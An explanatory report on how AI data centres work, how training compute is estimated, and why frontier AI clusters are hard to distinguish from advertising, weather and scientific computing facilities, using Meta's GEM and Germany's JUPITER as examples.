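# Why AI Computing Infrastructure Is Dual-Use and Hard to Tell Apart from Commercial Data Centres

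## What is an AI data centre, and what makes it dual-use?

An AI data centre is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence models. Most of the computing is done by accelerators, chips that perform huge numbers of simple calculations at once. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public databases of AI hardware, defines an AI data centre as one or more buildings close together, with a common hardware owner or operator, running chips specialised for AI. This definition does not depend on what the chips are used for. An operator may use the same site to test ideas, train a chatbot or serve one to the public, and many of the world's accelerators are used to rank advertisements.

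AI data centres concern governments in ways that ordinary data centres seldom did. Several states restrict exports of advanced accelerators because armed forces can use them. Some officials and researchers also want to know whether a rival state has a national AI programme, meaning an effort to build advanced AI that the state directs or controls, whoever owns the computers. Both aims require a way to tell what the computers are being used for, across a very large industry. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reported in the New York Times that the United States alone has about 5,500 data centres.

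The biggest AI sites stand out by size. According to Fortune (2026), a data centre built before the AI boom might have had 100,000 to 300,000 square feet of floor space (roughly 9,000 to 28,000 square metres) in a single city building. The Stargate site that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, covers 3.5 square kilometres of land.

### A training run, from storage to chiller

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine what the model outputs for a given input. A large language model has hundreds of billions of them, sometimes trillions. Inference means running the trained model, for instance to answer a question someone sends a chatbot.

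In a training run, storage drives hold the training data, which for a language model is mostly text cut into word fragments called tokens. Ordinary processors read a batch of tokens and pass it to the accelerators. These carry out a forward pass, in which the model predicts each next token, and then a backward pass, which calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error. The software adjusts every parameter slightly and takes the next batch. It also periodically saves a copy of the parameters to storage, so that if a chip breaks, the operator loses some hours of work and not the whole run. Nearly all the arithmetic in both passes is multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices, and accelerators are designed mainly to do this quickly.

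Each accelerator has its own fast memory, which is too small to hold a large model. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 4 terabytes for the parameters alone, which would fill the memory of fifty 80-gigabyte Nvidia H100s. Training needs further memory for intermediate results. *MLPerf Training v6.1*, a report on a set of industry benchmarks by the German technology site Hardwareluxx, gives this as one reason why developers spread training over many chips. The other reason is time, since a run that would take months on a few machines can finish in days or weeks on many.

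An accelerator that holds one slice of a model has to exchange parameters and intermediate results with the others to finish each step, over a network called the interconnect. The delays from this exchange grow with the size of the cluster. A Russian-language news report, *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026), describes how Nvidia's engineers hid much of the delay by scheduling the exchange separately for each matrix multiplication, so that data moves while the chips calculate. When they expanded a cluster from 4,096 to 12,288 accelerators, it kept 98.2% of its speed per chip. Nvidia reported this result for its own model, and less optimised software would do worse.

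Engineers pack the chips close together because shorter links are faster, but this concentrates heat. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes an Nvidia rack a little over two metres tall that holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, whereas racks in data centres without AI commonly draw about 10. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove that much heat from so small a space, so liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water. Chillers or cooling towers outside the building then release the heat into the air. A substation brings in electricity, and diesel generators usually provide backup power.

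A data centre's power use can be measured in two ways. IT power is what the computing equipment draws, and facility power is what the whole site draws, including cooling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts facility power at typically 1.3 times IT power. People who quote a site's size in megawatts do not always specify which measure they mean.

Inference uses the same kinds of accelerator but places different demands on them. It needs only the forward pass, and when a chip serves many users at once, memory often limits its speed and leaves some of its arithmetic capacity unused. Epoch AI's index of inference capacity accounts for memory, links between chips and support for low-precision arithmetic. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that, by this index, Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of its older H200, a far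 bigger gap than their peak arithmetic speeds suggest. The index is a calculated estimate, and a test with one real model reached only about half the predicted throughput. Even so, assessing a site by arithmetic speed alone can give a wrong picture of what it is good at.

### How much computation a cluster can do

The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does per second. Chips never sustain the peak speed on their data sheet, because they wait for memory, the network and repairs. Utilisation is the share of a cluster's peak FLOP/s that goes into the useful arithmetic of training. Utilisation varies with the job. In Nvidia's tests, speed per chip fell from 1,258 to 883 trillion FLOP/s when engineers lengthened the text sequences from 8,000 tokens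 to a million.

In guidelines for companies that must report the size of their models, the European Commission's AI Office (2025) multiplies these quantities together:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Suppose a company runs 10,000 H100s for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and runs at 40% utilisation, a little below the 50% the AI Office assumes in its examples.

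10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This calculation uses the H100's peak speed for 16-bit numbers. Its peak for 8-bit numbers is about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that most frontier training uses 8 bits. Epoch AI also bases its H100-equivalents, its unit for the capacity of sites with different chips, on the 8-bit peak. The AI Office counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers could nearly double the reported total for the same hall over the same three months.

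An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the cluster's 10,000 chips alone draw up to 7 megawatts. Processors, memory, network equipment and power conversion add to that. Epoch AI's general multiplier of 1.74 for these extras would bring the total to about 12 megawatts. A fair range is 10 to 13 megawatts of IT power, since the equipment seldom all runs at maximum power at once. At the usual ratio of facility power to IT power, the whole facility would draw about 13 to 17 megawatts. This is a modest industrial load, far below the hundreds of megawatts drawn by the best-known AI sites.

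Yet a cluster of that size could train a model with more computation than was used for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on the hardware and the length of the run, but labels the estimate low-precision. GPT-4 was probably trained on 25,000 Nvidia A100s, an older chip with a peak of about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, the training would have taken about 81 days.

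The largest training compute estimate published so far is for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. At nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, it is almost fifty times the figure for GPT-4. The estimate comes from Epoch AI's figures, which Aatish Bhatia charted for the New York Times and Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) relayed. The formula allows a rough check. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that about 100,000 GPUs ran at Abilene for 90 to 120 days. If each sustained the 1,060 trillion FLOP/s per chip that Nvidia's engineers reached with 12,288 chips, the total would be between 8 × 10²⁶ and 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This match is encouraging but only weak confirmation, because Infobae gives no source for the duration, Nvidia's figure comes from a demonstration on a different model, and Epoch AI may have started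 from the same reports. The 10,000 H100s in the example would need almost eight years to do as much computation, and finishing in 90 days would take about 320,000 of them.

These figures have wide margins of error. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. This method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models whose training compute Epoch knows. Published estimates can therefore reliably show a fiftyfold difference between models, but not a twofold one.

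Developers can also calculate training compute from the size of the model and its training data. For many language models, it is about 6 × parameters × training tokens; the AI Office's example of 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Outsiders rarely know both quantities, so they must work from the hardware. Someone with good information about the building can estimate the number of chips and their peak speed. The other two terms of the hardware formula, utilisation and duration, depend on the workload (the computation the machine is running) and cannot be determined from a chip count.

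### Two meanings of "dual-use"

In export-control law, a dual-use item is one that can be used for both civil and military purposes. The European Union's 2021 regulation defines the term in nearly those words and includes software and technology as well as goods. The American export rules have a similar definition but add uses in weapons proliferation. Because these definitions depend on what an item could do, a precision machine tool in a car-parts factory is dual-use even if it never shapes a missile component, as is an accelerator that has only been used to sort holiday photographs. Dual-use items need an export licence if they meet the criteria in control lists, which for accelerators are based on performance thresholds.

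President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 used "dual-use" more loosely. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as, roughly, a large model with broad abilities that performs well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples included helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control. This definition contrasts beneficial uses with harmful ones, and the harm could come from a criminal group or a malfunctioning system as well as from an army. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the phrase is still in use.

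The order applied the term "dual-use" to models, which are files of parameters, while export law applies it to equipment. A data centre full of advanced accelerators is therefore dual-use in the export sense even when every model on it is harmless.

### A machine without a fixed product

A general-purpose computer takes its task from a program in memory. Its operator can replace the program in seconds, and the hardware looks the same afterwards. With a lot of other dual-use equipment, an inspector can see what it makes. Someone who has walked along a bottling line, for example, knows roughly what the factory sells, and the owner would have to buy new parts and stop work to fit them before making a different product.

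Accelerators are less flexible than ordinary processors because their designers prioritised speed at matrix arithmetic, but very different tasks rely on that arithmetic. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky trained AlexNet, a pioneering image-recognition model, on two $499 Nvidia cards made for computer games. Blockworks' *Friday Charts* explains that the games drew their graphics with the same kind of parallel calculation. The overlap persists in far more expensive hardware. The MLPerf benchmarks that Hardwareluxx covered in November 2026 test training systems on both a large language model and a recommendation model, which predicts what users will click or watch next.

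A data centre's configuration can rule out some uses. For example, accelerators with slow links between them can handle many small, separate jobs but make a poor frontier training cluster, which is a networked group large enough to train one of the most capable models of its time. The hardware is much less helpful for telling which of the remaining uses a site serves.

### Four questions for an outside observer

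Someone who finds an unfamiliar site and wants to know whether it serves a national AI programme has to settle four things in turn:

1. Is this a data centre?
2. Does it hold accelerators, and how many?
3. What are they computing?
4. For whom?

Outdoor cooling units, a row of backup generators and a nearby substation together usually distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory. They do not show what hardware is in the racks, and even a good estimate of electrical power is not enough to determine the amount of computing. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has more IT power than Colossus 2, the Memphis site of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (1,037 megawatts against 946), but less computing capacity (818,000 H100-equivalents against 1.1 million), because the two companies use different chips. Estimates of computing capacity differ even for a site as well known as Colossus 2,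 perhaps because they date from different months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts it at 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

Even a reliable count of accelerators would not show what they are used for. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) together probably accounted for less than half of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025. That share includes research and inference as well as training. Google and Meta divide their own chips between frontier models and recommendation systems, in proportions that outsiders can only guess. An observer who knows only that a site houses accelerators therefore has no good reason to assume that a frontier model is being trained there.

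The same building can also change customers. Colossus 1, an older Memphis site, belongs to SpaceXAI, which absorbed xAI, the company that makes the Grok models. In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent all of it, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Epoch AI keeps separate databases of who owns AI chips and who uses them, and *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) limits its estimates of use to a handful of leading developers. Epoch AI's researchers acknowledge that even a perfect analysis of a site sometimes can't show who uses it, because rental agreements are often secret. Their figures for OpenAI are among their most reliable, and these depend on power totals that OpenAI chose to publish.

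## How does a cluster for advertising models differ from a frontier one?

A recommendation model estimates how likely a user is to click on an advertisement, watch a video or buy a product, so that a company can choose what to show next. *Software-Hardware Co-design for Fast and Scalable Training of Deep Learning Recommendation Models* (Mudigere, Hao et al., 2021) describes how Meta trained its recommendation models, which at the time needed more infrastructure than any of the company's other AI applications. Until then, Meta had trained them on machines that had little in common with a cluster for language models. The two kinds of system have since become much more alike, and the biggest remaining difference is the number of chips that work on one job.

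### How a recommendation model predicts a click

Suppose the model has to judge whether one particular user will click on an advertisement for running shoes. Much of what the company knows about the pair comes as categories: the user's identity, her country, the pages she follows, the advertiser. To do arithmetic with categories, the model has a table for each type, with one row per user, page or advertiser, and each row holds a list of perhaps 64 to 256 numbers. Engineers call these lists embeddings. The software looks up the rows that apply, combines them, and passes the result through dense layers, which multiply matrices much as a language model does. The output is a probability, which Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Kunlun*, a paper on Meta's advertising models, treat as a function of three things:

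P(click) = f(user, advertisement, the user's past actions)

During training, the software compares this probability with what the user did, then adjusts the dense layers and the few table rows it looked up. Engineers measure accuracy by normalised entropy, the model's prediction error divided by the error from always guessing the average click rate. *LLaTTE* (2026), an account of experiments with Meta's advertising models, reports that a reduction of 0.02% on the company's data is enough to affect revenue measurably. Small rounding errors can therefore reduce revenue.

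Embedding tables hold most of a recommendation model's parameters, but each training example uses only a tiny part of them. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of a production model at Meta with about 3.6 trillion parameters, which processed about 330,000 examples a second on 128 Nvidia B200 GPUs. If every example had used every parameter, as each token does in a simple language model, training would have needed about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter, some 25 times the combined 16-bit peak of the 128 chips. A parameter count in the trillions therefore does not mean that a recommendation model took as much computation to train as a language model of that size.

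### Why older recommendation clusters were a poor fit for language models

Memory used to be the main problem in recommendation training. *Understanding Training Efficiency of Deep Learning Recommendation Models at Scale* (2020) records that Facebook's engineers expected the tables to grow to several terabytes and thought this would push the industry towards specialised machines. At the time, Facebook spread its tables over many ordinary servers. Other servers fetched the rows they needed, calculated the adjustments and sent them back, often without waiting for one another.

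Companies then built hybrids. *Accelerating Recommender Systems via Hardware "scale-in"* (2020) describes two. Facebook's Zion kept the tables in the large memory of ordinary processors and did the arithmetic on GPUs next to them. Baidu's AIBox stored models of up to 10 terabytes on solid-state drives and used processor memory as a cache. After 250 training batches, the cache held about 85% of the rows the system needed.

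These designs suited models that read a few rows at a time. A language model uses a large share of its parameters at every step, so they have to sit in the accelerators' own fast memory, and most of the computation is matrix multiplication. Mudigere and colleagues wrote that a recommendation job in 2021 needed at least 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in total, 1 terabyte of memory, and 100 terabytes per second of bandwidth between memory and processors. A single B200 has more than twice that arithmetic speed, but less than a fifth of the memory and less than a tenth of the bandwidth. A machine built to these requirements would have had too little arithmetic speed for a large language model.

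The network traffic differed too. When GPUs train copies of one model on different examples, they have to average their adjustments, but much of that exchange can happen while they calculate. When tables are split across GPUs, each GPU needs rows that the others hold and cannot start on its dense layers until those rows arrive. This all-to-all exchange puts a heavy load on the network while the GPUs are mostly idle.

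ZionEX, the machine that Mudigere and colleagues introduced, already looked much more like a language-model cluster. It connected all its GPUs through a dedicated network that used RoCE, a method for moving data directly between the memories of different machines over Ethernet. With 128 A100s, it trained recommendation models of up to 12 trillion parameters, as much as 40 times faster than the older system. At two bytes each, those parameters would take 24 terabytes, more than the GPUs' memory could hold, so the engineers compressed the tables and kept less-used rows in slower memory. By 2024, Meta was also using RoCE for language models. *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2025) describes two clusters that the company built for its Llama 3 models, each with 24,576 H100s, and one of them used a RoCE network.

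Meta's engineers also changed the models, and began to process each user's history as a sequence of events using transformers, the type of model behind chatbots. Meta reports that accuracy improves steadily with the logarithm of the computation used, as it does for language models. Enlarging the dense layers then became a dependable way to earn more from advertisements, which gave Meta a reason to buy hardware for the same arithmetic that language models need.

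### GEM, Meta's largest advertising model

The clearest case is GEM, the Generative Ads Recommendation Model, which Meta described in November 2025. GEM has trillions of parameters in its tables and billions in its dense layers. Meta uses it mainly to train the hundreds of smaller models that choose advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, which learn partly from GEM's predictions. To reach this size, Meta used 16 times as many GPUs as before and raised utilisation by a factor of 1.43. Together, these changes account for the 23-fold increase in training speed that Meta announced.

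In August 2026 Meta reported that GEM was training on several thousand GPUs of the latest generation. Over the previous 12 months Meta had doubled utilisation to 20–25% and quadrupled total training FLOP. The other factor of two may have come from extra chips, since Meta doubled the number of GPUs for GEM in the last quarter of 2025, according to *2026* (2026), its post on business results. Meta has not published a breakdown to confirm this.

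Utilisation of 20–25% is high for an advertising model. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) reports 1.43% for a small ranking model on six GPUs and says low values are common where tables dominate. Hou and colleagues report 3–15% for earlier models of Meta's kind, against 40–60% for language models, and raised their own from 17% to 37% on B200s. Some language models now run at GEM's level. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for pretraining on Nvidia B300s, or 18% when restarts are included. An observer therefore could not safely infer from a cluster's utilisation which kind of model it was training.

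#### What GEM borrows from language models

Meta's engineers split the work in five ways. Three apply to the dense layers:

- Each GPU in a group of 128 to 256 stores a slice of the parameters and fetches the other slices shortly before it needs them.
- Several such groups work on different examples and average their adjustments.
- Some large layers consist of separate "experts", which the engineers place on different GPUs in the same server.

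Developers of language models use all three. The other two apply to the tables. Within a group of about 256 GPUs, each GPU holds a different part of the tables, and several groups process different examples in parallel. Splitting the tables across all the thousands of GPUs would give some GPUs far more work than others and slow the all-to-all exchange.

The engineers also match the traffic to the speed of the links. The eight GPUs in each server share very fast links, RoCE connects the servers within a zone, and slower connections join the zones. The heaviest exchanges stay inside a server. Only the averaging between groups may have to cross zones, and its messages are small enough for the slower links.

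Language-model training also uses low-precision arithmetic similar to GEM's. Using 8-bit numbers doubles a chip's peak speed but makes rounding coarser. GEM uses them for attention (the operation that relates the events in a user's history to one another) and for large matrix multiplications, in a format called MXFP8 in which small blocks of numbers share a scale factor. Layers that are more sensitive to rounding stay at 16 bits.

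Other work was specific to advertising. One user's history may contain hundreds of events and another's tens of thousands. Padding the short ones with blanks to equal length could waste half the computation. Meta therefore wrote software that skips the blanks, but then the busiest GPU had about 15% more work than the average one at each step, and the others had to wait for it. Pairing long histories with short ones recovered about 4%. *Generalized Dot-Product Attention*, a post on the site of PyTorch, the software library Meta uses for training, describes how the engineers also built their own attention program from FlashAttention 4, a fast program suited to the long, regular sequences of language models. On short and uneven advertising data, theirs was up to 3.5 times faster in the forward pass.

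Meta presents these changes as evidence that infrastructure for language models does not transfer directly to advertising. That is true of the software, but it runs on GPUs that anyone can use for language models. Training a language model on GEM's cluster would also take less adaptation than Meta's work did because, as its engineers point out, the makers of GPUs and their software already optimise mostly for language models.

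### How much computation GEM's cluster can do

Meta gives neither an exact number of GPUs nor a training period, so any estimate has to assume both. Suppose that GEM runs on 4,000 B200s, each with a 16-bit peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, at 20% utilisation for 90 days:

4,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.20 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At 25% utilisation, the result is 1.75 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a little below Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and about a sixtieth of its estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Meta's claim that GEM trains "at LLM scale" is fair by the standard of a leading language model from 2023, but greatly overstates GEM's scale by the standard of one from 2026.

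B200s are a fairly safe assumption, since both Hou and colleagues and the PyTorch post report work on them for Meta's advertising models. The peak speed is less certain, because Meta does not specify which peak it measures utilisation against. If its engineers used the 8-bit peak, the total doubles to between 2.8 and 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The total could also be lower. In the PyTorch tests, the attention program reached 1,145 trillion FLOP/s, which the engineers describe as about 97% utilisation of the chip's matrix circuits, although it is only half the peak on the data sheet. Meta limits these B200s to 750 watts, which probably slows them down. If the engineers measured GEM against this practical ceiling, the total falls to between 0.7 and 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Utilisation is usually measured against the data sheet peak, so the first estimate remains the most reasonable, but the full range spans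 a factor of five.

The 90-day period is a convenience, because GEM's training has no fixed end. Meta keeps training the model on new data to keep up with changes in what people want. Over a full year at the same rate, the cluster would perform between 5.7 × 10²⁵ and 7.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The hardware estimate is better evidence of what GEM's cluster could do than of how much compute went into GEM. The full version of the model that Hou and colleagues designed needs 154.9 billion FLOP for the forward pass on each example. The backward pass usually needs about twice that, so one pass through their 70 billion examples takes about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, which GEM's cluster could finish in four or five hours. These were experiments, and the production model may well be larger and train on far more data. Still, at the same compute per example, GEM would have to train on about 30 trillion examples in 90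 days to use 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### From Reels to Llama

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained how the company came to have so many H100s. In 2022 it was short of GPUs to train the recommendation models for Reels, its short-video service. He decided to order enough for Reels and the other feeds, and then to double the order, in case something else came along that Meta could not yet foresee. The chips were later available for Llama. (The Chinese developer DeepSeek had a comparable start with the computers of a trading fund.)

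By Zuckerberg's account, about half of Meta's chip order was spare from the beginning, although people sometimes say that Meta switched working advertising machines over to language models. Meta bought the chips for recommendation work and did not have to buy a different kind for Llama. An outsider who saw the purchase order in 2022 could not have learned about Llama from it, because Meta itself had no firm plan for the extra chips.

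More recently, Zhang and colleagues at Meta and the chip maker AMD reported that Meta trains recommendation models on tens of thousands of AMD's MI350X GPUs and has trained language models on clusters of more than 2,000 of the same chip. One type of chip therefore serves both uses in 2026, though this doesn't prove that individual machines switch between them. Google and ByteDance also rely on recommendation models with large tables and dense layers, so they could probably also use one type of chip for both, but this doesn't show how either company divides its chips.

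Software can slow such a move. When Meta adapted its recommendation models from Nvidia's chips to AMD's, the translated programs ran well below the speed the chips allowed, and further tuning made training up to 1.5 times faster. Engineers gave AI agents dozens of the programs to tune, and the agents succeeded on more than 80% of them in about a tenth of the usual development time. This obstacle is likely to shrink as the agents improve.

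A converted fleet could supply a large amount of training compute. Suppose Meta took 20,000 MI350Xs off recommendation work and trained one language model on them for 90 days. Each chip has a 16-bit peak of 2.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and 30% utilisation is a moderate assumption.

20,000 × 2.3 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is about five times the estimate for GPT-4 and a ninth of the one for GPT-6 Astra. The company would lose advertising revenue, however. Meta credits the launch of GEM with 5% more purchases and other "conversions" from advertisements on Instagram, and 3% more in Facebook's main feed. These are Meta's own figures, but if they are roughly right, stopping the training of such models for three months would be expensive. The chips would not prevent a state from using a company's recommendation clusters for a national programme, but the state would have to compensate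 the owner or overrule it.

### Accelerators that serve advertisements

After training, advertising models have to rank the candidate advertisements each time someone opens Instagram, before the page loads. Since late 2025 Meta has used a system called the Adaptive Ranking Model for some of this. Meta says the model has about a trillion parameters, too many for one GPU, so the engineers split its tables over several. The response takes roughly a tenth of a second, and utilisation is 35%. To save time, the software analyses a user's history once per request and reuses the result for every candidate advertisement.

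It is much less clear how many accelerators do this work. Zhang and colleagues mention hundreds of thousands of AMD GPUs at Meta, mostly in connection with inference. That figure covers all the models Meta runs on those GPUs, including chatbots, and excludes the Nvidia GPUs and Meta's own MTIA chips that also serve models. It shows that Meta's inference fleet is very large, but nobody can derive the advertising share from it.

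Machines used for serving models are easy to reassign to other inference. Meta's engineers can load a trillion-parameter ranking model in under ten minutes, and a language model of similar size could take about as long. Moving the machines to frontier training is harder, because a serving system needs fast links only among the few GPUs that share one copy of the model.

### The number of chips in one job

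GEM is unusually large for a recommendation model. Most of Meta's other recommendation jobs are small, and there are many of them because each feed or type of advertisement may have its own model. Zhang and colleagues count millions of attempts to run such jobs. The table compares the sizes they report with those of GEM and two language models.

| Training job | Chips working together |
|---|---|
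| Meta's recommendation jobs, middle half | 8 to 64 |
| Meta's recommendation jobs, 99th percentile | 128 |
| GEM (2026) | several thousand |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters (2024) | about 16,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026), according to press reports | about 100,000 |

At 25% utilisation, a cluster of 4,000 B200s would take 14 years to do the computation that went into GPT-6 Astra. This is a difference of scale, and a company with many such clusters could narrow it by joining them.

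Some physical differences remain. Meta cools its B200s and MI350Xs with air, so it limits the B200s to 750 watts instead of the standard 1,000. GEM's servers hold eight GPUs each, while the liquid-cooled racks at many frontier sites link 72. Neither feature reliably indicates advertising work, because Hou and colleagues' software also runs on GB200s, which Nvidia sells in liquid-cooled, 72-GPU racks.

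The network matters more. A hall with 20,000 GPUs could run about 300 recommendation jobs of 64 chips each, or one large language model, and the operator would choose between them in the scheduling software. The small jobs need fast connections only within each group of 64, while the language model needs good connections across the whole hall. GEM's training shows that engineers can tolerate slower links between zones if they keep the messages small, but they cannot do without those links. Adding them to a finished hall means new switches and cables, so an operator who wants to change over quickly has to install them in advance.

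## How different are the computers of weather centres and trading firms?

Weather services ran some of the world's largest computers decades before anyone trained a language model. Traditional forecasting computers differ fundamentally from AI clusters because their processors and arithmetic suit a different kind of problem. The newest computers at trading firms, however, use the same racks as frontier AI sites, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek started out on a trading fund's cluster.

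### How a computer steps the weather forward

A numerical weather forecast divides the atmosphere into a grid. *MAUSAM* (2025), a comparison of forecasting systems during the South Asian monsoon, describes the main model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) as covering the globe at a spacing of 9 kilometres and forecasting 10 days ahead. At that spacing, the grid has about 6.3 million columns of air. ECMWF splits each column into 137 layers, making about 860 million cells, each with its own temperature, pressure, humidity and wind. The computer uses the laws of motion and heat to calculate how every cell will change over the next few minutes, then repeats the calculation from the new values.

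One small part of an update is the effect of wind. If air blows from the west at speed u into a cell of width Δx, then over a time step Δt the cell's temperature T changes roughly as follows:

T(new) = T − (u × Δt / Δx) × (T − T(west))

With a wind of 10 metres a second, a step of 450 seconds and a cell 9,000 metres wide, the fraction in brackets is 0.5. If the air to the west is 1°C colder, the cell cools by 0.5°C. Real models use many more formulas, and more elaborate ones. A 10-day forecast takes 1,920 of these 450-second steps. Halving the grid spacing quadruples the number of columns and usually halves the time step too, so the forecast takes about eight times as much computation.

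Forecasters have used high-precision arithmetic because the updates add small changes to large numbers. Air pressure at sea level is about 100,000 pascals and may change by less than 1 pascal in a step. In the 16-bit format most common in AI training, neighbouring numbers around 100,000 are 512 apart, so adding 1 would change nothing. Weather models traditionally used 64-bit (double-precision) numbers, whose rounding errors are far too small to matter. ECMWF moved most of its forecast to 32 bits in 2021, which is still two to four times as many as AI developers use for most of their arithmetic.

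Forecasters have mostly run these models on CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in ordinary servers. A weather program does only a little arithmetic on each number it fetches, so memory speed matters more than the chip's peak speed. It also contains many branches, such as separate calculations for cells with ice clouds and cells with rain, and CPUs handle branches well. Moving such a program to other chips means rewriting large amounts of old code. MeteoSwiss, the Swiss weather service, rewrote its code and has run physics-based forecasts on GPUs since 2016, but few others followed quickly.

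Traditional supercomputers train language models very poorly. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) points out that several famous supercomputers, including China's Sunway TaihuLight, focus on double-precision arithmetic and do not support 16-bit arithmetic. Japan's Fugaku is fast but lacks circuits for multiplying matrices in bulk.

JUPITER, a German supercomputer with separate CPU and GPU sections, shows the size of the gap. According to Glenn Lockwood's pre-launch notes, the plan for the CPU section was more than 1,300 servers with a combined double-precision speed of about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Five H100s have the same peak speed for 16-bit numbers. Running constantly at full speed, the CPU section would need more than 130 years to do the computation that went into GPT-4. Using 32-bit numbers would only cut this to about 65 years, so no change of software would turn such a machine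 into a frontier training cluster.

### Forecasts without the equations

Since about 2022, researchers have also trained neural networks to forecast the weather, using ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) describes how ECMWF's engineers train their network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). They first train it to predict the atmosphere six hours ahead, then to continue from its own predictions for up to 12 steps, or 72 hours, to limit the build-up of errors. A 10-day forecast takes only 40 six-hour steps, each computed by multiplying matrices. ECMWF wrote AIFS with PyTorch, the library that Meta uses for its advertising models.

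Training such a network takes little hardware by the standards of language models. Google DeepMind's engineers trained GraphCast, one of the best-known forecasting networks, for about four weeks on 32 TPU devices, as *GraphCast* (2022) records. If these were TPU v4s, Google's current generation at the time, each had a 16-bit peak of 2.75 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Even at full utilisation the total would have been:

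32 × 2.75 × 10¹⁴ × 2,419,200 ≈ 2.1 × 10²² FLOP

This is a thousandth of the estimate for GPT-4, but the resulting model still produced very good forecasts. *AIFS* (2024) reports that networks from Google, Huawei and Nvidia beat the leading physics-based models on many standard scores.

Weather services now use these networks every day. AIFS became operational in February 2025, and a version that produces 51 slightly different forecasts, to show how uncertain the outlook is, followed in July. *Beyond Resolution* (2025), a review of weather data for Alpine energy companies, says that AIFS produces a 10-day forecast in minutes on GPUs and uses about a thousandth of the energy of a conventional system. That comparison covers only making the forecast, and AIFS still depends on physics-based models. ECMWF used one to make ERA5 and uses one to combine each day's observations into the starting point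 for AIFS. The review still calls ECMWF's physics-based system the operational backbone of European forecasting, so ECMWF will still need CPUs.

A forecasting centre can also borrow GPUs. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) thanks two European bodies, PRACE and the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, for awarding access to two shared research machines, Leonardo in Italy and MareNostrum 5 in Spain. Other researchers have trained the language models Minerva on Leonardo and Salamandra on MareNostrum 5. Each machine therefore ran both weather models and language models on the same chips, although the models differ in size and purpose.

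Suppose a government says that a site with 20,000 accelerators is for weather forecasting. Machine-learned forecasting alone would not justify that many, since training a network like GraphCast takes dozens of chips and running it takes fewer. Physics-based climate simulation might, because a model with cells about a kilometre wide can use all of a very large GPU machine. Such simulation needs high-precision arithmetic, so the claim would be plausible only if the chips were good at it.

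### National machines for science and AI

JUPITER, which Germany bought for science and opened at the Jülich research centre in September 2025, is good at both simulation and AI. insideHPC's *Ceremony Marks Launch of the Exascale Supercomputer JUPITER* (2025) describes it as a machine for detailed scientific simulations and for training the largest AI models. Its GPU section has about 24,000 of Nvidia's GH200s, each of which joins a CPU to a GPU of the same generation as the H100. Lockwood compared this section to Meta's clusters of about 24,000 H100s. Meta built two clusters of that size for its Llama 3 language models.

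If Jülich gave the whole GPU section to one language model for 90 days, at the 16-bit peak of an H100 and 40% utilisation, it could do:

24,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about three and a half times the estimate for GPT-4 and one-thirteenth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The machine has many users, however. Nvidia counted 33 German and other European teams among the first, and they would notice if they lost access to it for three months.

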